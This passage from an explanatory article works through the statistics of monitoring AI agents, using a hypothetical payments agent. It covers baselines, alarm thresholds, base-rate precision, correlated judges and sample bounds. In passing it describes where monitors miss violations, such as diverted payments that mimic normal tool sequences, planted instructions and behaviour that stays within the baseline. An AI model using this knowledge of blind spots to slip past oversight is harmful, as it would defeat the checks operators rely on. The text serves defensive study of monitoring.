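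| Retrieved text | A search returns a new contract with different payment terms | The document collection, at the risk of using old terms |
| Tool results | The purchase order is missing, or the bank's system fails to respond | Nothing in live use, though simulated tools can do it in tests |
| Other agents | A purchasing agent has just changed the order | Little, if another team or company runs that agent |

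Most of this variation is useful. An agent that ignored its tool results would pay an invoice whether or not the purchase order existed.

Differences also build on each other, because each action and its result become part of the context for the next choice. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a measure of consistency that compares an agent's behaviour after identical histories. Training agents with this measure as a reward made them more consistent, so developers can reduce some variation that operators can't.

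### The same task ten times

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary when nothing in the task changes. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta carried out each of 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs at a temperature of 1. The tasks included emailing a colleague, finding a free slot in a calendar and calculating the value of a warehouse's stock. The agents used ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs had to start with the model or the software serving it.

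Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. For the order of tool calls, the measure was

$$1 - \frac{d(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the two lists of tool names and $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Suppose the payments agent looks up the supplier, checks the order and pays, but in another run skips the check. One deletion separates the lists and the longer has three entries, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

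The measure for tool inputs was the number of values two runs share at a given step, divided by the number of distinct values across both. For example, two transfers with the same account and currency but different amounts share two of four distinct values, which gives 0.5.

| Tasks | Similarity of tool order | Consistency of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Clearly specified | 0.89 | 0.72 |
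| Ambiguous | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ambiguous tasks were requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call". The agents' closing messages to the user matched word for word in less than 5 per cent of comparisons. Ten runs of a task produced 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences on average, depending on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found 2.3 to 4.2 different tool sequences per ten runs when four models answered 200 questions.

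Yagubyan describes the variation in inputs as benign because it was not significantly related to whether the agent completed the task correctly. Much of it was reworded search queries and differently formatted dates. For a payments agent, however, the inputs include the account number and the amount, and a diverted payment can have the same tool sequence as a legitimate one. A monitor that compares only tool names, which vary less than inputs, would miss the diversion, while one that compares all inputs would have to allow for a lot of harmless rewording. An operator can do better by treating the inputs separately, letting free text vary but comparing the account number with the supplier's record.

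Tool order did predict success. Where the ten runs had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent where it was lower. Yagubyan therefore suggests flagging any run that departs from a reference sequence. But because the comparison is between groups of ten runs, it shows that agents make more mistakes on tasks they handle inconsistently, not that a run that differs from the rest is the mistaken one. Mehta found a similar relation that held after controlling for question difficulty, but it was moderate. Depending on the measure and model, a randomly chosen failure looked less consistent than a randomly chosen success 62 to 78 per cent of the time.

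Yagubyan also found that 60 per cent of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and recommends that monitors check only those steps. But the tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging three tool calls, so most first differences could hardly have occurred later. The pattern may well be general, since Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs averaged about 31 tool calls and also tended to diverge early, often within the first few per cent of tokens. That still doesn't justify the recommendation, because an early difference is usually harmless and a monitor that stops after two calls would miss a forbidden transfer at the eighteenth call.

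The exact figures may not carry over to current agents. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, each category had only three or four tasks, and real tools would add more variation.

### Stable averages and unstable runs

Averages over many runs vary much less. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested agents on 258 scenarios in which a simulated user sends images and the agent must use tools to act on them, for example by filling a shopping cart. It repeated the whole set three times with two models that each succeeded in about 41.5 per cent of scenarios. The standard deviation of the average success rate was only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6.

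A steady average can come from very unsteady runs. Suppose the payments agent asks a person for approval in 30 per cent of its runs. One version might always ask about the same 3,000 of the day's 10,000 invoices. Another might have a 30 per cent chance of asking about any invoice, independently of the rest. The second version's daily total would also stay close to 3,000, with a standard deviation of

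$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 46$$

because the random differences largely cancel out. Yet if the company submitted the same invoice twice, this version would treat it differently 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The daily totals would hardly reveal which version the company had.

The repeated runs by Ma and colleagues leave the same question open. If every scenario had independently had a 41.5 per cent chance of success on each run, the standard deviation between runs would have been about 3.1 percentage points. The smaller observed figures suggest that many scenarios had the same outcome each time. However, three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and Ma and colleagues report only averages.

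Bjarnason and colleagues can answer it for the coding experiment, because they counted successes for each task. DeepSWE-preview's average success rate looks stable, at 34.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. From the ten repeats, however, they estimated that in five attempts it would solve 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time, leaving about 37 per cent with mixed results. Devstral-2 was better and steadier, but about 27 per cent of its tasks would still have had mixed results. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both the average success rate, to measure capability, and the share of tasks solved on every repeat, to measure reliability.

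Success rates also give little information about the steps the agent took. In the Apple study, a separate score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the final state of the simulated apps matched the expected one. About half of the scenarios that scored at least 0.8 still failed the full review, for instance because the agent had made an unintended change or ignored part of an instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of outcomes, action sequences and costs separately, and notes that varying action sequences make compliance audits harder.

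A monitor that tracks daily averages can therefore detect a change that affects many runs, such as a faulty update, but it is of little use for detecting rare violations. If both of the agent's daily violations were skipped approval requests, the approval rate would fall by 0.02 percentage points. The rate already varies by about 0.46 points from day to day in the second version of the agent described above.

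### Behaviour given a context

The natural way to describe an agent's behaviour is as a conditional probability, $P(a \mid c)$, the probability of action $a$ when the context is $c$. There is one such distribution for every context. A baseline that pools all past runs estimates something else:

$$P(a) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(a \mid c)$$

This is a mixture in which each context is weighted by how often it occurs. An action can be common in the mixture but very rare in the current context, or the reverse.

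Suppose 1 per cent of the payments agent's runs belong to a month-end batch, and 90 per cent of those pay more than 30 invoices. Among the other runs, only 1 in 10,000 pays that many. The pooled probability is

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.009$$

A pooled baseline therefore treats the batch as an event that happens in fewer than 1 run in 100, even though it is what the agent should be doing that day.

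Now suppose that another 1 per cent of runs concern an order that the company has cancelled. The agent is forbidden to pay these, and does so only once in 1,000 such runs. In all other runs it makes a payment 95 per cent of the time. The pooled probability of a payment is

$$0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.94$$

If the amount is also ordinary, the forbidden payment looks normal. A baseline built only from cancelled orders would assign the payment a probability of 0.001, which could trigger an alarm.

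In practice, the monitoring software cannot condition on the whole context, which may run to thousands of words, so it uses a few features of it. If none of those features shows that the order was cancelled, the software again compares the forbidden payment with a mixture of cases that includes permitted payments.

### Ten features, 1,024 contexts

Adding more features soon leaves too few runs in each context. Ten yes-or-no facts about a payment, such as whether it is month-end, whether the supplier is new and whether the bank details changed recently, make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible contexts. Even if a day's 10,000 runs were spread evenly, each context would have only about ten.

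Ten runs are not enough to show what is normal. If an agent legitimately takes some action in one run out of ten, the chance that the action never appears in ten runs is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. When it first appears, the monitor may treat it as new behaviour.

Real runs are also spread very unevenly across contexts. If each of the ten facts is true of 10 per cent of payments, independently of the others, the context in which none is true gets about 3,490 runs a day. A particular context with three true facts gets about five runs a day, and one with four gets about one every two days. The 848 contexts with four or more true facts make up over 80 per cent of the possible contexts, and each gets less than one run a day on average.

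Collecting data for longer has limited benefit. After 90 days and 900,000 runs, 386 contexts would still have an expected count below one. In that time the company may also have changed the model, the instructions or its suppliers, so the oldest runs may no longer reflect how the current agent behaves.

The operator thus has to choose between a broad baseline, which has plenty of data but mixes contexts that should be separate, and a narrow one, which compares behaviour only within similar contexts but has very little data. The broad baseline flags the month-end batch and passes the payment on a cancelled order. In contexts with hardly any data, the narrow one raises alarms or, if the operator makes it more tolerant, misses violations. Those rare contexts may also matter most, since a large payment to a new supplier in a foreign currency is a natural opportunity for fraud.

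One compromise is a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each fact and adds them up, which takes 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The model can then make predictions for a combination missing from its data, but only by assuming that the facts don't interact. That assumption can fail, for example when changed bank details and a request for same-day payment are each routine on their own but together warrant a phone call.

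The operator can also blend the two estimates, relying more on the narrow one as its data grow. If a context has $n$ past runs, the blend might be

$$\hat p = \frac{n\,p_{\text{narrow}} + k\,p_{\text{broad}}}{n + k}$$

where $k$ is a number the operator chooses. Suppose a particular kind of month-end run has occurred ten times and paid more than 30 invoices in nine of them. With $k = 50$ and the pooled probability of 0.009 from above, the estimate is about 0.16. The next such batch no longer looks like a rare event, but still looks much less normal than it is. A smaller $k$ would correct this faster and would also let a handful of bad runs redefine what is normal.

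### How operators build baselines for agents

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) gives a detailed design for agents' baselines. It is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual in April 2026. The task force has not endorsed it, and it expires on 17 October 2026.

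The draft requires two baselines for each agent. The recommended window is 24 hours for the short-term baseline and 90 days for the long-term one, and the software has to compare new behaviour with both. A growing gap between them may mean that someone is shifting the agent's behaviour gradually so that a later attack looks normal. At a minimum, each baseline records:

- how many events, such as tool calls, the agent produces per minute, and of which kinds
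- how many different tools it uses, and what each task costs in computing
- how concentrated its payments are on a few recipients
- where relevant, how its activity varies by hour and by day of the week

These quantities are mostly pooled. The schedule covers hours and weekdays but not the date, so the minimum set would not identify a month-end batch as normal. A 24-hour baseline contains no data from the previous month-end, and a 90-day baseline covers only about three month-ends. The draft allows companies to add features, but adding them brings back the shortage of data.

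For each event, the software computes a deviation score between 0 and 1 from the rate, the kind of event, the choice of tool and a comparison with similar agents. The draft leaves the weights to whoever builds the system. A score of 1 means the largest deviation observed during the baseline window, so one strange but harmless run in that period lowers the scores of later deviations.

Sharif gives the example of an online shop's agent whose payments are typically around $40 and go through the payment service Stripe 95 per cent of the time. A planted instruction makes the agent attempt repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service, with 15 events in 30 seconds. The new recipient, the unusual service, the speed and the high share of payments among the events all count towards an alarm. This attack is easy to detect because almost everything changes at once. A single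 $40 payment to the attacker through Stripe would differ from the usual payments only in its recipient, and shops often pay new recipients.

The draft also compares each agent with a peer group, a set of agents that share a purpose or role. A recognised authority signs the group's membership. The comparison helps most when an agent is new or has a short history. If five subsidiaries of a company ran the same payments agent at the same volume, together they would have about 49 runs a day per context in the even-spread example, instead of ten. The comparison also makes it harder to shift the standard by manipulating one agent. But a peer group is also a broad baseline, so a subsidiary that buys fresh fish every morning will look abnormal beside one that pays rent once a month. Peers that use the same model also share its weaknesses, so a faulty update may change them all in the same way and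 none will look unusual.

To separate legitimate changes from suspicious ones, the draft requires a signed record for every change to the agent's code, supporting software or model version. A sudden shift in behaviour without such a record counts as a warning sign. A company that rents its model can keep this record complete only if the provider announces every update.

According to IT Brew, a trade news site, the security vendor Abnormal AI surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 43.6 per cent had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. In the same survey, 87 per cent of teams said they had mostly or comprehensively put behavioural baselining into operation, but that answer covered people and systems in general. Abnormal AI sells behavioural security software and benefits when companies worry about this problem, so the percentages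 are weak evidence of how common it is. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the vendor, blames poor inventories: many companies don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. A company needs an inventory before it can set a separate baseline for each agent, but an inventory doesn't reduce the number of contexts each agent meets.

Sharif acknowledges that the method cannot detect behaviour that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". Neither a better inventory nor more data would remove this limit. If the payments agent had sent a small share of each payment to the wrong account since its first day, its short-term and long-term baselines would both include the theft, and so would those of any peers built the same way.

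## How an anomaly score becomes an alarm, and how often the alarm is right

Even with a good baseline, the operator must still choose the score at which to raise an alarm. The scores of compliant runs and violations overlap, so any threshold will miss some violations or flag some compliant runs, and usually both. When violations are as rare as they are for the payments agent, nearly all alarms can be false even if the monitor seldom misclassifies a run.

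### Moving the threshold

Suppose the monitor scores each run of the payments agent in standard deviations from the baseline's average. Suppose also that the scores of compliant runs follow a bell curve centred at 0, and those of violations follow an equally wide one centred at 4. This assumption favours the monitor, because some violations, such as paying an invoice twice, look routine. The curves still overlap, so an odd but legitimate run may score 3 and a violation may score 2.

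| Alarm if the score exceeds | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 2.33 | 95.3% | 0.99% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0.003% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes almost all the false alarms, but the monitor then misses half the violations.

The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the monitor never raises an alarm and both rates are 0 to the point where it always raises one and both are 100 per cent. Raising alarms at random would produce a diagonal line between these points, and a better monitor's curve rises further above that line.

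Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant run. It is 50 per cent for random alarms and 99.8 per cent for the two bell curves above. But the area averages over many thresholds that no operator would use, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out. The paper instead sets a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate and looks for the threshold $t$ with the highest detection rate within that limit:

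$$\max_t R_1(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_0(t) \le \alpha$$

Here $R_1$ is the detection rate and $R_0$ the false-alarm rate.

### The best rule for given information

A better algorithm can improve the trade-off, but only up to a limit set by what the monitor observes. A monitor might, for example, record only whether each payment's account is new and whether the amount is unusual for that supplier.

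| Observation | Compliant runs | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known account, usual amount | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Known account, unusual amount | 6% | 20% | 3.3 |
| New account, usual amount | 3% | 20% | 6.7 |
| New account, unusual amount | 1% | 30% | 30 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation in a violation divided by its probability in a compliant run. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule raises alarms on the observations with the highest ratios first and continues down the ranking until it reaches the permitted false-alarm rate. A limit of 1 per cent allows alarms only on the last row, which detects 30 per cent of violations. A limit of 10 per cent allows alarms on the last three rows and detects 70 per cent. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate would replace some high-ratio observations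 with lower-ratio ones and so detect fewer violations.

To detect 95 per cent of violations, the monitor would also have to flag five-sixths of the payments in the first row. It would have to pick them at random because it cannot tell the payments in that row apart. Its false-alarm rate would then be 85 per cent.

Ray applied this result to gates on AI agents in July 2026. For each rate of missed violations, there is a lowest achievable rate of false alarms. No rule, combination of rules or extra layer of software can go below it using the same information, so ten models voting on the account and the amount could not beat the figures above. More information can lower the limit, but only if it helps separate violations from compliant runs. A record of which invoices the company has already paid would help with duplicate payments, while the colour of the supplier's logo probably would not.

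Many monitors do worse than this limit because the best rule needs both columns of probabilities, and a baseline built from past runs estimates only the first. The anomaly score therefore ranks runs by how rare they are among compliant runs. The yearly insurance premium scores high because it is rare, even though a violation would hardly ever look like it. An operator may get better alarms from the same data by also learning what violations look like.

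The limit also assumes that the monitor's decisions don't affect what it observes next. This is reasonable for a monitor that only reads a log, but a gate that blocks an agent can change what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems with identical ROC curves and identical behaviour when nothing intervenes. After a block, one system finishes safely and the other may attempt a new violation. The second system needs more blocking, but an operator cannot tell which system they have from records made without a gate.

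### How far apart the two distributions are

The total variation distance measures how well any rule could separate two distributions. If $P_v$ and $P_c$ are the distributions of observations in violations and in compliant runs, it is

$$d_{TV} = \max_A \left[P_v(A) - P_c(A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_v(x) - P_c(x)\right|$$

where $A$ is any set of observations. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An alarm rule amounts to choosing a set $A$ of observations that raise an alarm. $P_v(A)$ is then its detection rate and $P_c(A)$ its false-alarm rate, so by definition

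$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le d_{TV}$$

Rules that involve chance obey the same bound, because they are averages of rules that don't.

In the payments example, the differences between the two columns are 60, 14, 17 and 29 percentage points. Half their sum is 60 points, so the distance is 0.6. Flagging the last three rows reaches the bound, with 70 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms. The bound is looser at other points on the curve. At 95 per cent detection, it implies a false-alarm rate of at least 35 per cent, but the best rule has a rate of 85 per cent.

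A monitor with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms needs a distance of at least 0.94, which is hard to reach if some violations look like ordinary work. Suppose one violation in ten is a duplicate payment whose recorded features have the same distribution as those of compliant runs. The monitor flags these violations at the false-alarm rate $f$, so even if it catches all the others, its detection rate is at most $0.9 + 0.1f$. To reach 95 per cent, it would have to flag at least half of all compliant runs.

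### Two violations among 10,000 runs

Suppose the payments agent's monitor does detect 95 per cent of violations and flag 1 per cent of compliant runs. On a typical day it catches about 1.9 of the 2 violations and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,998 compliant runs, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

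$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.0002$, $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, the share of alarms that are true, called the precision, is 1.9 per cent.

Before an alarm, the odds of a violation are 1 to 4,999. An alarm multiplies them by $d/f = 95$, which is strong evidence, but the odds are still only about 1 to 53. For half the alarms to be true, $d/f$ would have to be 4,999. If detection stays at 95 per cent, the false-alarm rate must fall from 1 per cent to about 0.019 per cent, or roughly two false alarms a day. Better detection hardly helps, because with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, even a monitor that caught every violation would have a precision of only 2 per cent.

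The operator can also raise precision by raising the threshold. Under the two bell curves, the daily results would be as follows.

| Alarm if the score exceeds | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 227 | 0.9% |
| 2.33 | 1.91 | 99 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 13 | 11% |
| 3.66 | 1.27 | 1.3 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 76% |

At a precision of 50 per cent, the monitor detects only 63 per cent of violations, although its AUROC is still 99.8 per cent.

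Test results can greatly overstate precision when failures are more common in the test set than in use. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* had close to perfect precision on a test set in which 87 per cent of runs were failures. With a detection rate of 63 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, precision would be 25 per cent if one run in twenty failed, 6 per cent if one in a hundred did, and about 0.13 per cent at the payments agent's base rate. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alarms a team can handle. If scores followed the bell curves, a team that can review 20 alarms a day would set the threshold at about 2.9 and receive 1.7 true alarms a day.

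A monitor with low precision can still be useful. If a review costs €20 and the reviewer always recognises a violation, checking 102 alarms a day costs about €2,040, or €1,070 for each violation found. That is well worth paying if a violation costs the company €20,000. Automatically suspending the agent at every alarm would be much worse, because it would interrupt about 100 legitimate runs a day.

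The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay attentive when 98 per cent of alarms are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) cites research showing that repeated false warnings can make people less trusting of a monitor and less willing to respond. People may behave similarly when they approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention. Most requests may have deserved approval, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it gives reviewers little practice at refusing.

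### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same arithmetic to computer security. Its example is a hypothetical site with a few dozen workstations that produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, belong to an intrusion. This base rate is a tenth of the payments agent's.

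Even if the detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66 per cent of its alarms would be true:

$$\frac{0.00002}{0.00002 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.66$$

With a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent, the share of alarms that are right falls to about 58 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection. Axelsson suspected that operators would ignore a system that was right so rarely. He cited studies of power stations and factories which indicated that people lose faith in an alarm well before its reliability falls that low, but he knew of no comparable experiments in computer security.

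These results follow from Bayes' theorem and apply to any detector with the same rates. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess, and a different base rate would change the required false-alarm rate. For the payments agent, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 with perfect detection would make about two-thirds of alarms true.

Axelsson also compared the requirement with published tests of the detectors of his day. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. This comparison is much weaker evidence about current monitors. It rests on only three studies, one of which used simulated traffic and did not name the systems it tested. Axelsson also stressed that nobody had shown the requirement to be impossible to meet.

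### What the absence of an alarm means

If the payments agent's monitor catches 95 per cent of violations, it misses an average of 0.1 a day among about 9,900 runs that raise no alarm. A run without an alarm therefore has a 99.999 per cent probability of being compliant.

A run that raises no alarm is very likely to be compliant, mostly because violations are rare. If the operator switched the monitor off, 99.98 per cent of runs would still be compliant. With a monitor that caught only half the violations, about 99.99 per cent of runs without an alarm would be compliant. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse, because the probability stays near 1 whatever the detection rate.

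About 1 in 99,000 silent runs contains a violation, compared with 1 in 5,000 of all runs. But the operator has so many silent runs that they contain about 36 missed violations a year, and they would contain 365 if the monitor detected 50 per cent of violations. These yearly totals are more informative than the probability for a single run.

The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring if the base rate rises. Suppose a faulty update causes violations in one run in ten, and the detection rate stays at 95 per cent. The monitor would then miss about 50 violations a day, or roughly 1 in every 180 runs that raise no alarm. The detection rate may well fall too, if the new violations look different from those in earlier tests.

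### Grouping alarms and watching riskier runs

Operators can review related alarms together as one case. Suppose the 100 daily false alarms come from ten causes, such as the month-end batch or a change in a supplier's invoice format, and software groups them correctly. A reviewer would then see about 12 cases a day instead of 102, and about 16 per cent of them would be true. However, a reviewer who dismisses the whole month-end group could also dismiss a diverted payment inside it.

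A false-alarm rate can look better or worse depending on whether the operator counts individual tool calls or whole runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. If each of a run's 20 tool calls had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 18 per cent of compliant runs would raise at least one. With the same rate per call, only 1 per cent of compliant runs would raise one if false alarms always affected every call in a run together.

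Real alarms may fall between these extremes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a detector for calls that leak information, calculates that a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per call would flag about 69 per cent of runs if calls were independent. The observed rate was 59 per cent, because flags clustered in the same runs. An operator who plans to stop whole runs therefore needs to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per run, not per call.

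The operator can also concentrate on runs where violations are more common. Suppose 500 of the payments agent's daily runs involve a new account or recently changed bank details, and one of the two violations occurs among them, a base rate of 1 in 500. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the monitor produces about 0.95 true alarms and 5 false ones a day in this group, so 16 per cent of these alarms are true. If the operator monitored only these runs, it would miss the violation among the other 9,500.

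Risky runs may also cause more false alarms, because legitimate behaviour in them is more varied. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a test of a simple detector that flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7 per cent of "hard negatives", harmless examples that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, 11.7 per cent of the detector's alarms would be true if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9 per cent if they were all hard negatives. If the false-alarm rate in the payments agent's risky group were 3 per cent instead of 1, about 6 per cent of alarms there would be true.

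*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests that the operator can give each group its own limit on false alarms. The operator then needs enough compliant runs and violations from each group to measure its false-alarm and detection rates, and several groups in the paper's test data had too few. Separate limits also don't help if the score already makes full use of the feature that defines the group. For example, if the score already rises by the right amount when an account is new, considering the account's newness again adds no information.

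### When a second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes

A second reviewer, often a language model, can examine each alarm before it reaches a person. Anthropic uses two stages to decide whether its coding agent may carry out an action. A fast classifier answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model examines the same input again, this time reasoning step by step.

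On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged only 0.4 per cent. But adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a separate test set with only 52 examples. If the same rates applied to the payments agent's runs, precision would rise from about 0.2 to 4 per cent, and the operator would still get about 40 false alarms a day.

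This large improvement is consistent with Ray's limit, even though both stages read the same input. The fast classifier was probably far from the best rule for that input, so more reasoning could improve on it. A second stage may also have more information than the first, as when a judge reads a full transcript that the anomaly score reduced to a few numbers.

A second stage receives only what the first one flags, so it helps only if it clears false alarms without clearing too many true ones. Suppose a judge confirms 90 per cent of the violations that the payments monitor flags, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant runs in general, which would be about 500 a day if it checked them all. These figures don't determine how many of the monitor's 100 false alarms the judge would also flag, so it might clear few of them.

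| Share of the monitor's false alarms that the judge repeats | False alarms left per day | True alarms left per day | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as if errors were independent | 5 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 60% | 60 | 1.7 | 2.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% |

In the last row, the second stage makes detection worse because it removes some true alarms and no false ones. Ray applies the same kind of calculation to gates that block an action when any of several judges objects. The judges' individual error rates only bound the gate's error rates, and where the gate's rates fall within those bounds depends on how often the judges err on the same cases.

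High correlation is plausible because both stages can lack the same fact. If the finance director approved the insurance premium by phone, the approval is missing from both the data behind the anomaly score and the transcript the judge reads, so both stages may flag the payment. The first stage also selects difficult cases for the second, since its false alarms are compliant runs that look like violations. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* encounters this problem when it searches the alarms for runs that resemble known safe ones. Its safe examples are runs that the monitor confidently passed, which may not be representative of the safe runs that the monitor flagged.

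Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared cheap classifiers with language models as graders of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the most confident errors of a classifier called Jev, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. Passing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable thresholds. The size of the effect may differ when the task is finding violations rather than grading texts.

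Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes an even more redundant panel, whose best member alone outperformed the majority vote. Choosing stronger models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation between accurate models, as well as between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture.

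### Adding a signal from another source

A signal based on different information can improve precision much more. Suppose the bank checks whether the name on an account matches the supplier's name. Among the runs that the monitor flags, this check also flags 80 per cent of the violations and 0.5 per cent of the compliant runs. If the operator sends a run to a reviewer only when both signals flag it, the reviewer receives about 1.5 true alarms and 0.5 false ones each day, so about 75 per cent of the alarms are true. The detection rate falls from 95 to 76 per cent, and the bank's check would not catch duplicate payments, because they go to the right supplier.

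The operator could instead review a run when either signal flags it. This would catch more violations but add the bank's false alarms to the monitor's. Which combination is better depends on how much harm missed violations cause and how much effort reviews take.

Anthropic separates information in a similar way. One classifier checks tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Another classifies the agent's actions using only the user's messages and the tool calls, so a planted instruction in a tool result cannot influence it directly. An attacker has to get past both, which Anthropic argues is much harder than getting past one. The argument is sensible, but the published error rates cover only the classifier for actions, so they don't show how much the combination helps.

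Signals from separate sources can also be wrong about the same run. A fraudster who opens an account under a name close to the supplier's and asks for the usual amount might pass both the bank's check and the monitor. To find out how much a second signal adds, the operator has to measure it on runs the first has already flagged, because its overall error rates do not show how often both are wrong together.

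## What statistical assurance a monitor can give

The payments monitor's 95 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-alarm rate are invented. A real operator has to estimate such rates from a limited number of reviewed runs. Statistical methods can show how far off these estimates may be, and some can keep an error rate below a chosen limit if certain assumptions hold, but they don't establish that a particular run was compliant.

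### Scores, alarms, intervals and guarantees

A monitor and the people who test it can produce four kinds of statement, which are easy to confuse.

| Statement | Example for the payments agent | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | This run's 34 calls are 3.5 standard deviations above the average | One run, compared with past runs |
| Alarm decision | The score is above 3, so the monitor raises an alarm | One run and a threshold that someone chose |
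| Confidence interval | The monitor detects between 86 and 99.5 per cent of violations like those in the test | A rate over many runs |
| Guarantee | The agent pays no supplier more than €50,000 a day | Every run, if the assumptions hold |

A confidence interval is a range for an unknown rate or average, computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. An operator would be misusing the term by saying that the run of 34 calls fell "outside the 95 per cent confidence interval" to mean that it fell outside the range of normal runs.

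Suppose 10,000 past runs average 20 calls with a standard deviation of 4. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of runs make between 12 and 28 calls, however many runs the company records. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is much narrower, from 19.92 to 20.08, and shrinks as the company records more runs. A monitor that used this interval as the normal range would raise an alarm on about 90 per cent of runs, because it would accept only those with exactly 20 calls.

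The 95 per cent isn't the probability that an alarm is correct either, since that also depends on how common violations are.

### No violations in 3,000 runs

Suppose staff choose 3,000 runs at random, review each one perfectly and find no violation. If a share $p$ of all runs contained a violation, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

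$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The operator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of runs contain a violation. At 10,000 runs a day, there could be up to about 10 violations a day.

The payments agent actually commits two violations a day, and at that rate 55 per cent of such samples would contain none. To bring the upper bound down to two a day, the operator would need a clean sample of about 15,000 runs. At the agent's actual rate, a sample of that size has only a 5 per cent chance of being clean.

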